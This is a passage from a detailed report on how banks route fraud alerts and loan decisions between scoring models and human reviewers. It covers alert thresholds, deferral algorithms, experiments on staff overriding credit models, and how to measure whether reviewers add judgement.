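4. The software saves that view and shows its recommendation, which is to refuse, with a risk of 24% based on €3,000. It marks the income as the point of disagreement. She enters the confirmed figure, and the risk falls to 21%.
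5. She makes the final decision. Keeping her view and changing it take the same number of clicks and the same one-line reason, so neither is the easy way out.

If the €150 had been one month's overtime, she would have chosen "refuse", seen that the software agreed, and closed the file. But their agreement wouldn't have shown that she had read the payslip, because the form alone leads to the same answer.

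Suppose 15 of her 50 hard files meet the condition in step 1, and forming a first view adds a minute to each. That takes 15 minutes a day, which leaves an average of 18 seconds less for each of the 50 files. Phone calls would take longer, but she would need to make them under any procedure that settled the question.

No experiment has tested this combination, and step 1 can miss a serious error. If a credit agency has attached a stranger's unpaid debts to an applicant's record, the model may put her risk at 60%. Her form and payslip agree and no field is empty, so the software would immediately show the reviewer its recommendation to refuse her. To catch cases like hers, the bank would also have to ask reviewers for a first view on some files that look clear, and accept that most of this extra work won't change the decision.

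## Which cases should reach a person, and how many?

When a bank asks reviewers for a first view on some clear-looking files, it leaves them less time for doubtful ones. The bank makes a much larger choice about reviewers' time when it sets the alert threshold, the score above which software sends a payment to an analyst. The threshold determines the analysts' workload before anyone designs a screen.

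### What a threshold costs in staff

Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. An analyst needs 15 minutes for each alert, so she can review 28 in a seven-hour day. The bank can choose between a loose detector and a strict one.

| | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of honest payments flagged | 1% | 0.2% |
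| Correct alerts a day | 900 | 700 |
| False alerts a day | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| All alerts a day | 10,890 | 2,698 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 26% |
| Analysts needed | about 389 | about 96 |

A better screen can't close that gap. If a redesign cut each review from 15 minutes to 10, the loose detector would still need about 259 analysts.

The loose detector flags 200 more frauds a day but raises 8,192 more alerts. Reviewing them takes 2,048 hours, or just over ten hours for each extra fraud. At €36 an hour, each extra fraud costs about €370 to find, even if the analysts recognise every fraud they see. The bank would pay that to stop a €5,000 transfer to a criminal, but not to stop a €60 card payment.

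These inputs are invented, and banks' own alert counts are hard to find. The nearest public figures come from Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pix handled 5.94 billion payments a month in 2025, or nearly 200 million a day. Customers contested 0.030% of payments, and the banks accepted complaints about 0.0056% of all payments, which is about 11,000 a day. The true fraud rate must be higher, since some victims never complain.

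At that lower fraud rate, the imaginary bank would see 56 frauds a day instead of 1,000. The loose detector would still raise about 10,050 alerts, and the bank would need about 359 analysts to review them, but only one alert in 200 would be an actual fraud. When fraud is this rare, the workload depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags legitimate payments.

The daily total also doesn't show when alerts arrive. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through. When Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, 52% of alerts expired this way under one fixed rule. Moving the same number of staff hours to the times when alerts arrived reduced this to 2%. They found no public data on how long a review takes or how accurate analysts are, so they assumed both,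 and the percentages could be quite different at a real bank.

More review doesn't always catch more fraud. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a security team whose software acted on any alert that nobody had time to check. When analysts could check only 12% of the alerts, the team stopped 97% of attacks but acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they checked every alert, the team acted on only 0.7% of harmless events but stopped only 88.5% of attacks, because the simulated analysts dismissed one in ten real attacks.

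### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates two things that the staffing table mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a detector can tell fraud from honest payments. The criterion is how much evidence it requires before it raises an alert. If *H* is the share of frauds flagged and *F* the share of honest payments flagged, then:

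$$
d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]
$$

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The loose detector has a sensitivity of 3.6 and the strict one 3.4, so they are almost equally good. They differ mainly in their criteria, which are 0.5 for the loose detector and 1.2 for the strict one. If the bank raised the loose detector's threshold until it flagged only 0.2% of honest payments, it would still catch about 77% of the frauds, compared with 70% for the strict detector.

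The theory also gives the best criterion, in a formula that David Green and John Swets set out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). The detector should flag a payment when the evidence is at least *β\** times as likely to come from a fraud as from an honest payment:

$$
\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{fraud})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alert}}{\text{cost of a miss}}, \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}
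$$

Suppose a fraud that gets through costs €500 and a review costs €9, which is 15 minutes at €36 an hour. A false alert costs €9, and a miss costs a net €491 because the bank doesn't pay for a review. With 999 honest payments for every fraud, *β\** is about 18, and the best criterion for the loose detector is 0.8. At that setting, the detector catches 84% of frauds and flags 0.45% of honest payments. This produces about 5,370 alerts, which take about 192 analysts to review.

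The bank can get the same answer more simply by reviewing any payment whose chance of being fraudulent is above 1.8%, because 1.8% of €500 is €9. If holding an honest payment also does €10 of harm to the customer, the cut-off rises to 3.7%.

The formula assumes the bank can hire the 192 analysts. A bank with 96 would have to make the loose detector stricter, and would then catch about 76% of frauds. Real models' scores also don't follow neat bell curves, so a bank would do better to count its past alerts at each threshold than to rely on the formula.

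### Reviewers who expect a false alarm

An analyst also has a sensitivity and a criterion, and the detector's settings can change hers. People tend to respond less to an alarm that has often been false, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Habituation makes people click through a familiar warning, whereas someone who has seen too many false alarms may read the alert and not believe it. In a 1995 laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. An analyst who did the same with the loose detector would take 8% of its alerts seriously, and if she chose them at random, she would miss nearly all the fraud.

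Professionals don't always behave this way. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of which were false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted later. The controllers could watch the aircraft directly and often acted before the alert sounded. Fraud analysts, by contrast, usually learn of a payment only when the software flags it.

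People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if no alarm has misled them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

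The effect comes mostly from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that people become more reluctant to say "yes" as targets become rarer, while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. The formula for the best criterion partly justifies this reluctance, since *β\** rises when fraud is rare. It becomes a mistake when people adjust to the rarity but not to the cost of a miss. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to wandering attention, which a reminder about costs would be unlikely to fix.

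Most of this research uses pictures, whereas a bank reviewer reads records and compares documents. Fingerprint comparison is closer to that work. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) report in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* that people who mostly see matching pairs become more likely to call a non-matching pair a match. A reviewer could make the same error when comparing payslips with application forms, since nearly all of them agree.

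The prevalence effect could cancel out the advantage of the loose detector. Suppose analysts miss 10% of frauds when 26% of their alerts are real, and 30% when only 8% are. With the strict detector, they would catch 630 of the 700 frauds in their alerts. With the loose one, they would catch 630 of 900, and the bank would be paying 293 more analysts for the same result. The two miss rates are invented, but they lie within the range the experiments found.

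Feedback affects which way people's judgements drift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were told after each case whether they had been right became less willing to call something a target as targets grew rarer. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. If a fraud analyst blocks an honest payment, the customer will phone within the hour, but a fraud she clears may surface weeks later on somebody else's desk. She therefore hears mostly about her false alarms, which probably pushes her towards clearing payments.

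It is hard to train people out of the effect. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including having two people search together and making them slow down. Only short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and they also increased false alarms. Telling people to expect more targets may not be enough. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, a study of how people check for counterfeit money, cites one experiment in which errors followed the true frequency of targets rather than what participants had been told, and another in which expectations also mattered. The more dependable remedy is to make targets more frequent by sending reviewers fewer cases that are very unlikely to contain one.

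### When a person should take the case

Under a threshold, only the model's score determines which cases go to a person. Software can also use an estimate of how well the reviewer is likely to do on each case. The firm should send her a case when the software's lowest-cost decision would cost more, on average, than her decision and her time combined.

Suppose that accepting a fraudster's application for a bank account costs €1,000 and rejecting an honest customer's costs €57. Suppose also that a human reviewer misses 30% of fraudsters, wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants, and costs €9 per file.

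| Chance of fraud | Software's cheapest decision | Its expected cost | Reviewer's expected cost | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Accept | €5 | €22 | Software |
| 4% | Accept | €40 | €32 | Reviewer |
| 60% | Reject | €23 | €194 | Software |

When the chance of fraud is 4%, for example, the software would accept the customer and lose €40 on average (4% of €1,000). The reviewer would lose €12 through missed fraudsters and €11 through wrong rejections, and her time would cost €9, for a total of €32. On these figures, she is worth consulting when the chance of fraud is between about 3% and 11%, a range much like the German banks' yellow light. At 60%, the rule doesn't send her the case because she would let too many fraudsters in, although a customer rejected by software may still have a legal right to ask for a person.

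A bank could find that 900 cases fall in the band on a day when its team can handle 500. It then has to decide who gets what. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, write this as a single problem for each batch of cases:

$$
\max_{A} \sum_{i}\sum_{a} p_{i,a}\,A_{i,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a} A_{i,a} = 1 \ \text{ for every case } i, \qquad \sum_{i} A_{i,j} \le H_j \ \text{ for every person } j
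$$

The options *a* for each case are to accept it automatically, reject it automatically, or send it to a particular person *j*. *A* is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and *p* is the estimated probability that an option leads to a correct decision. Each case gets exactly one option, and each person gets at most *H* cases, the number they can handle in the batch. The paper prints the formula as a minimum, but its text describes a maximum. Alves and colleagues account for costs by giving expensive mistakes more weight when they train the models that estimate *p*.

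It helps to assign the whole batch of cases at once. Suppose two reviewers can take one case each. The first has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2. The second has a 90% chance on case 1 and a 60% chance on case 2. If the software goes through the cases in order and picks the best person for each, the first reviewer gets case 1 and the second gets case 2, with only a 60% chance of being right. If they swap, both cases have a 90% chance of a correct decision.

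### Tests on simulated fraud analysts

Testing such methods requires knowing what every reviewer would have decided on every case, which no bank knows. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, therefore simulated 50 analysts reviewing a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and, for many, on the score from the bank's model. One group relied heavily on the score, another considered few details, and a third was more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

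The simplest method ranked applications by the model's score, rejected the top 5%, gave the next ones to analysts at random until their capacity ran out, and accepted the rest. Two more complex methods first predicted which analyst would do best on each case. The researchers scored each test by adding up the errors, counting a missed fraud as about 19 times as serious as a wrong rejection, so lower scores are better. The model alone scored 918. With the mixed team, the simplest method scored 746 to 768, depending on staffing, and both complex methods did worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspect that the past data contained too few frauds for the software to learn which analysts were good at catching them.

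The most sophisticated method did win with teams whose habits were easier to predict, such as those with analysts who looked at few details. The results for analysts who leaned on the model are more useful for a bank. On their own, these analysts were about as accurate as the standard group, but with the simple method their team did worse, scoring about 815 against about 740 for the standard team, because their opinions mostly repeated the model's.

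The effect of deferral on fairness depended on the method and the team. The model alone rejected honest applicants in one age group about three times as often as those in the other. Randomly assigning cases to the mixed team widened the gap slightly, while the most sophisticated method narrowed it slightly when analysts could take half of the cases. When the team consisted of the analysts who were harder on older applicants, the gap grew under every method.

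The 2024 paper used smaller teams of nine artificial analysts, and the assignment software divided the alerts equally among the analysts and a model. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 alerts, in units of one missed fraud, under the middle of the three cost assumptions, where a wrong rejection counts as 0.057 of a missed fraud.

| Who decided | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything rejected | 4.79 | 5.27 |
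| Model only | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Shared out at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Assignment under workload limits | 3.4 | 3.19 |

In the first column, the new method cut the cost by about a quarter compared with the model alone, but sharing the alerts out at random achieved half of that reduction. Across all the tests, Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors. Their method was clearly better than random sharing in five of the six scenarios, but no better in the sixth, where wrong rejections had the lowest cost and there were fewer alerts.

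These costs leave out the analysts' pay, which for a bank could easily exceed the savings. The researchers also designed the simulated analysts to do better, on average, than rejecting every alert, because otherwise the analysts would have been useless. The simulations therefore show how to distribute work among people known to help, but not whether real analysts help.

### When the software is sure and wrong

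Deferral sends a person the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. The German couple who planned to live on severance money would probably not be among them. The software found no income, so a model trained on similar records might put their risk near the top of the scale and refuse them without a person reviewing the case. Deferral would probably also miss a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary shopping, because a model may give it a very low score.

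Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, argues that being able to rank payments by score doesn't show that it is safe to let software decide the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Banks get confirmation of fraud weeks late, and only for some payments. Deng proves that unless a bank assumes something about how fast fraud changes, its past observations can't rule out that the software is now right about every payment it handles, or that it is wrong about every one. A bank therefore needs some idea of how quickly its evidence becomes outdated, and it needs people to check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

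The same analysts do those checks. In tests on three sets of financial-crime data, Deng's method let software settle 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, while people reviewed 24%, 46% and 43%. The shares add up to more than 100% because people also checked some of the automatic decisions. With too few checks, the bank had to wait longer before automating any cases, and with too many, the checks used up the time that automation had saved. At a bank with a million payments a day, reviewing even 24% would take more than 8,000 analysts.

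Random checks also find rare errors slowly. The strict detector leaves 300 frauds among 997,302 unflagged payments, or about one in 3,300. If each of the 96 analysts checked two of these payments a day, the team would find a missed fraud roughly every 17 days. The bank would find more by taking most of the checks from payments just below the threshold, but it would then learn little about frauds that the model scores as very low risk. Random checks find errors faster in lending, because wrong refusals are likely to be much more common among refused loans than fraud is among payments.

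### When the reviewer changes

The rule for deferral needs an estimate of how often the reviewer is wrong, and that figure may change once the software begins choosing her cases. Even telling her that the software has passed a case to her can affect her decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients who were short of breath and asked them to choose treatments. For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Others saw a message in place of the wrong prediction, saying that the model was deferring to them. They regained part of the lost accuracy but left more sick patients untreated than clinicians working without AI.

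One possible reason is that they took the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fraud analyst who sees "no score available" might do the same and clear the payment. But in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, people became more accurate when the system told them it had deferred but didn't show its prediction. A bank can't tell from either study how its own analysts would respond, so it would have to test the wording on them.

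Reviewers also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly identified about 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues designed software that sends a person fewer cases when her accuracy is likely to be low. In an image-sorting test with simulated experts, this made the whole system 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than when the software ignored the time of day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models a person's accuracy based on how many cases she has already done.

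With this approach, the software estimates how a reviewer is doing only from the cases it sends her, so if it classifies her as tired and stops sending them, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use the record of her accuracy to monitor her, and that the software takes over more decisions as she tires, including any it gets wrong. Breaks and a shorter queue would deal with tiredness without either problem.

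Finally, a reviewer who sees only doubtful cases may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. If every application in her queue has something odd in it, an odd address stops standing out. Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without use also applies, because new analysts learn from easy files what normal income and spending look like. The simulations did not include this effect, since their artificial analysts made the same errors whatever they had seen before.

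Alves and colleagues warn that if software can identify the best analysts, it will send them the hardest cases. Their error rates will then rise, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that they have become careless. In their 2024 paper, they suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time, so that the firm can compare people on equal terms and update its estimates of how each one performs. These cases would also ensure that she still saw ordinary files. Two of them among her 28 would take half an hour a day, and the bank would have to leave that time out of her quota if it wanted her to read them.

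## Do bank staff who can override a model improve its decisions?

A bank can't assume that its staff improve a model's decisions, as Alves and colleagues could with their simulated fraud analysts. A reviewer who overrides a model may correct a mistake or spoil a good decision, so her overrides help only if the results are better than the model would have achieved alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make results worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment with pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.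 In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved a lot since, which makes a reviewer's job harder. Suppose she reverses 40% of a model's wrong recommendations and 4% of its right ones. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 40 and introduces 36 new errors, leaving 96. If a new model gets only 50 wrong, she corrects 20 and introduces 38, leaving 68. Her judgement is as good as before, but the bank would now make fewer errors without her overrides, unless she knows something the model doesn't.

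### A slider on the credit limit

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the value of such knowledge on 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers, not banks, and they let customers pay for goods later, in effect a short interest-free loan. All of them subscribed to Credit2B, a service that collects its members' payment records, uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay late, and converts the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

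Before the experiment, the screen showed the model's credit limit as a single number that the lender couldn't change. Most lenders used the Credit2B report as paperwork for approving credit. Some had to follow it strictly, while others could depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's consent. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider with the model's limit in the middle, "Conservative" at the left end and "Aggressive" at the right. Lenders were instructed to move the handle if they had private information about the customer. Moving it changed the limit on the report, so the report could still document the approval.

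Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so nobody knows how often lenders used it. The researchers inferred its use from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount actually lent. Before the experiment, the gap averaged about 51% in both groups. It then grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Lenders with the slider raised a few customers' limits a lot and cut many others a little, but didn't lend more in total.

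The researchers counted a customer as defaulting when a payment that was on time one month became overdue the next. Over the following two months, defaults fell 13% more in the slider group than in the control group. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

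Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider ended up with worse payers. Their total sales orders also rose much more than the control group's, so some probably accepted extra risk to win business, though the order data didn't show which customers placed the orders.

Lenders with the slider often disagreed about the same customer, and their adjustments varied by more than three times the size of the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that each lender had their own information. Guesswork would also produce disagreement, but two other findings support their reading. The adjustments predicted who paid on time, which guesses wouldn't do, and lenders were more likely to have written a comment about a customer before moving far from the model's limit.

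The trial has limits as a guide for banks. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Because the control group could also depart from the model, the trial compared more discretion with less and provides little evidence about removing people altogether. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, also reports lower credit risk and more orders among lenders with the slider.

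### Committees that expected a score

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, staff started with far more information about customers than any software had. Few of its borrowers have audited accounts, so a loan officer collects the figures in person. To estimate a restaurant's sales, she might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the price of a meal. A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then decides. If it can't decide, it passes the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both are expensive for loans that average less than $1,300.

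In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) added a credit score to this process in a four-month pilot at eight branches. They randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures: the committee saw no score, saw the score while discussing the file, or recorded a decision before seeing the score and could then revise it.

Committees that saw the score spent more time on difficult applications, such as those for larger amounts, and left over 40% fewer applications undecided. The software calculated the score from information already in the file, so they learned little from it that was new. Other committees made a decision before seeing the score. Three-quarters of their improvement came at that stage, and they almost never changed their decision after seeing the score. Their loans were similar in size to those of committees that saw the score from the start,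 and defaulted about as often.

Paravisini and Schoar conclude that committee members worked harder because they expected a score to appear, even though their pay didn't depend on it. Perhaps they cared about looking like good judges of credit. In the laboratory studies of advice timing, by contrast, people often revised their first answer. A bank that copied the Colombian procedure might get more careful first decisions but couldn't count on staff to correct them on a second look.

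Defaults fell and loans became more profitable in the pilot branches compared with similar branches that had no scores. This evidence is weaker than the results on effort, because the researchers chose the eight branches rather than drawing them at random. But by the fourth month, committees had also begun to decide more of the applications that had no scores. They may have learned to guess the score, and if so, the trial would understate the scores' effect.

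### Bankers with a fair AI and a biased one

Reviewers did much worse in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which the EDPS cites in its guidance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The applicants were 528 members of the public. In the lending version, each applicant had received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which the researchers tripled. The applicant had then chosen how much to repay.

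Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The banker earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had paid back. A third of the professionals worked alone, another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used all six facts, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, shows the screen, which had plus or minus signs beside every fact and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told people that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

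Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, the two professions together had favoured women and Germans, though the bankers considered separately showed no clear bias. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained, and people still overrode the AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred.

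Overriding didn't pay either, as the bankers' average earnings show.

| Units paid back on a loan of 100 | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

Without AI, the bankers did no better than picking at random, and advice didn't help because they mostly ignored it. Across both professions, people chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. The AI's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 applicants. The sums were also tiny, and a game about returning €4.30 has little in common with judging whether a household can repay. Still, the professionals were completely free to override the AI, and their overrides improved neither the outcome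 nor its fairness.

### Loan officers and software since 2024

The most direct comparison between people and software in consumer lending is *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment at a large car lender. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for a bank that sends those loans to its analysts. Each loan went through only one process, so the experiment didn't test overrides, but it shows that human judgement doesn't necessarily improve decisions on difficult loans.

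Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers work for a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the study, people made all the company's lending decisions until 2020, software made them from 2021, and in mid-2023 the company brought back loan officers to decide with the AI's advice. The officers added more profit over the AI's recommendations alone when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that doesn't fit a standard field, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

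In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This account comes from Lu's own university, but it usefully balances the Joint Research Centre's result by suggesting that how a firm asks its staff to treat the AI can affect how well they use their discretion.

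### Why the results differ

The three experiments with the most detail differ in what staff knew, what they earned and what they could do.

| | Supplier slider | Colombian committees | European bankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the model lacked | Often, from dealing with the customer | Some, from visiting the business | None beyond the generic AI's six facts |
| Pay | Not observed | Depended on the size and performance of the loans | Depended on what one applicant paid back |
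| Choice | Any limit on a scale | Decide, refer or investigate | One of two applicants |
| Result | Fewer late payments, mainly from little-known firms | Fewer undecided cases | No better than without AI |

The best explanation for these differences is whether staff know something the model doesn't. The slider helped with companies that had little data for the model to learn from, and the Chinese loan officers added most when they used soft information. The European bankers had no extra knowledge to add. The car loan results also fit if complex files mostly give underwriters more figures to combine, which software does better, rather than facts the software lacks.

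Paying staff for results is not enough by itself, since the European bankers had that incentive and gained nothing. It probably matters more for people who know something useful. A loan officer on a sales bonus may know that a restaurant is losing customers and keep quiet. Slides on *Rise of the Machines* cite 2013 research in which loan officers had a reason to manipulate even the hard figures in a file to get applications approved.

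The form of the choice affects how much of a reviewer's opinion reaches the decision. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, a reviewer's own estimate by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate gives her opinion the weight

$$
w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_r^2}
$$

where *σ_m* is the model's typical error and *σ_r* is hers. Here *w* is 25/125, or 20%. If she moves the model's figure a fifth of the way towards her own, the typical error falls from 5 points to about 4.5, so even a worse judge can improve the estimate. If she moves it halfway, the error rises to about 5.6. A slider allows the small step, but a choice between approving and refusing takes all of her opinion or none of it.

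The weight *w* depends on what she knows. When she has read the German couple's severance agreement, her error for that case is much smaller than the model's, and *w* is close to 1. If she instead started from the model's figure and adjusted it slightly, her errors repeat the model's, and combining the two estimates helps little. None of the experiments varied only the form of the control, so this explanation for their different results is calculated and has not been tested.

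### What the override control should allow

If discretion mainly adds private information, a bank should let reviewers easily move far from the recommendation in either direction, with the most room where the model has little data. If discretion mainly adds noise and bias, the bank should keep the permitted range narrow, ask for evidence and monitor which customers gain or lose from overrides. Ben Green's critique of oversight rules leans towards the second reading, which the European bankers also support, while the suppliers support the first.

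Both readings can be right about different files at the same desk, so one rule for all overrides would be wrong for some of them. A better control would ask what the reviewer's disagreement rests on, and treat each answer differently:

- **A wrong or missing figure.** The payslip and the form show different incomes. She corrects the field and the software runs the model again. This is no longer an override, and she doesn't have to defend it as one.
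- **A fact that the model has no field for.** The couple will live on severance money until a pension starts. She attaches the agreement and can decide either way.
- **A different view of the same facts.** She thinks that the model is too harsh on people who have recently changed jobs. She can make a small change herself, and a colleague has to agree to a larger one.
- **A business reason.** The bank wants to keep the customer and will accept more risk. She records this separately, and somebody with authority over the bank's risk approves it.

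In the slider trial, staff used the same slider whether they thought a customer was safer than the model estimated or wanted the customer's orders. Anyone who later compared the adjustments with the payment records would have mistaken some commercial decisions for bad judgements of risk.

Reviewers can make small changes even when the model only gives a yes or no. For example, the applicant goes over the 40% cap by €50 if the extra income on her payslip was only one month's overtime. A reviewer who still thinks she is a good risk can lend her a seventh less over the same period instead of refusing her or breaking the cap. This cuts the instalment from €350 to €300, which brings her exactly to the cap.

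Reviewers could abuse such a control by claiming to have a new fact when they only want the wider range, and a gut feeling can pass for soft information. Requiring a document would prevent some of this but also exclude what an officer learned by counting tables in a restaurant. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend letting staff justify their overrides and monitoring the results for new biases. This is slower than checking documents but doesn't exclude that kind of knowledge. The professionals they interviewed also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, which the four answers would partly provide.

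Limits on the third kind of override could cause legal trouble in Britain. If a colleague must agree to every substantial change and usually refuses, the bank may find it hard to argue that the reviewer has the authority the ICO's draft guidance expects. The bank could address this by letting the colleague decide the case afresh, with the same authority, instead of only vetoing the reviewer's decision.

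A lender who sees a slider with a wide range may also conclude that the model is unsure and move the slider further than she otherwise would. Costello and colleagues accounted for the width and got similar results, but a designer could still use this effect by making the range wide where the training data include few similar customers and narrow where they include thousands. That would work only if the bank had checked that the model is less accurate for customers with few similar cases in the data.

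Finally, the software should save the original recommendation, the change and the reason, which Credit2B's slider did not. If twenty reviewers in a year attach severance agreements, the bank can add a field for them so that the model can account for severance pay without an override. This would slightly reduce the reviewers' advantage. Something similar may already have happened in the slider trial, where staff made no measurable improvement for private companies with social media accounts.

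## How can a firm tell whether its reviewers exercise judgement?

Once the software saves each recommendation and each change, a bank can calculate its override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the recommendation. Auditors often ask for this figure, and a lender that has to show meaningful human review may want to use it as proof. The rate can mislead, though, whether it is zero, which looks like rubber-stamping, or 4%, which looks like judgement.

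### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, and two reviewers each handle 10,000 of them. Reviewer A overrides 60% of the model's errors and 1% of its correct answers. Reviewer B overrides 4% of cases at random without reading them. Every case has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
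|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, of 500 | 300 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden, of 9,500 | 95 | 380 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 4% |
| Final accuracy | 97.05% | 91.4% |

An auditor who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the two apart, although B makes nearly three times as many errors. B would have made fewer errors by approving everything unread, which is correct 95% of the time.

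A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the bank replaced the model with one that is right in 99% of cases, A's rate would drop to 1.6% with no change in her judgement. Wei You Pan also points out in his column for The Business Times that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even where people rarely intervene.

The bank can learn more by having a senior colleague recheck a sample of overrides. About 76% of A's overrides were right, compared with 5% of B's, so 50 from each reviewer would be enough to show the difference. But the colleague would miss the errors that the reviewers let through, which are among the cases they accepted. About one in 48 of A's accepted cases is wrong, compared with one in 20 of B's.

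### Catching wrong advice and keeping right advice

A firm needs two rates, taken separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the keep rate is the share of correct ones that she leaves alone. A has a catch rate of 60% and a keep rate of 99%, while B's are 4% and 96%. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and *c* and *k* are the catch and keep rates, then:

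$$
\text{final accuracy} = p\,k + (1-p)\,c
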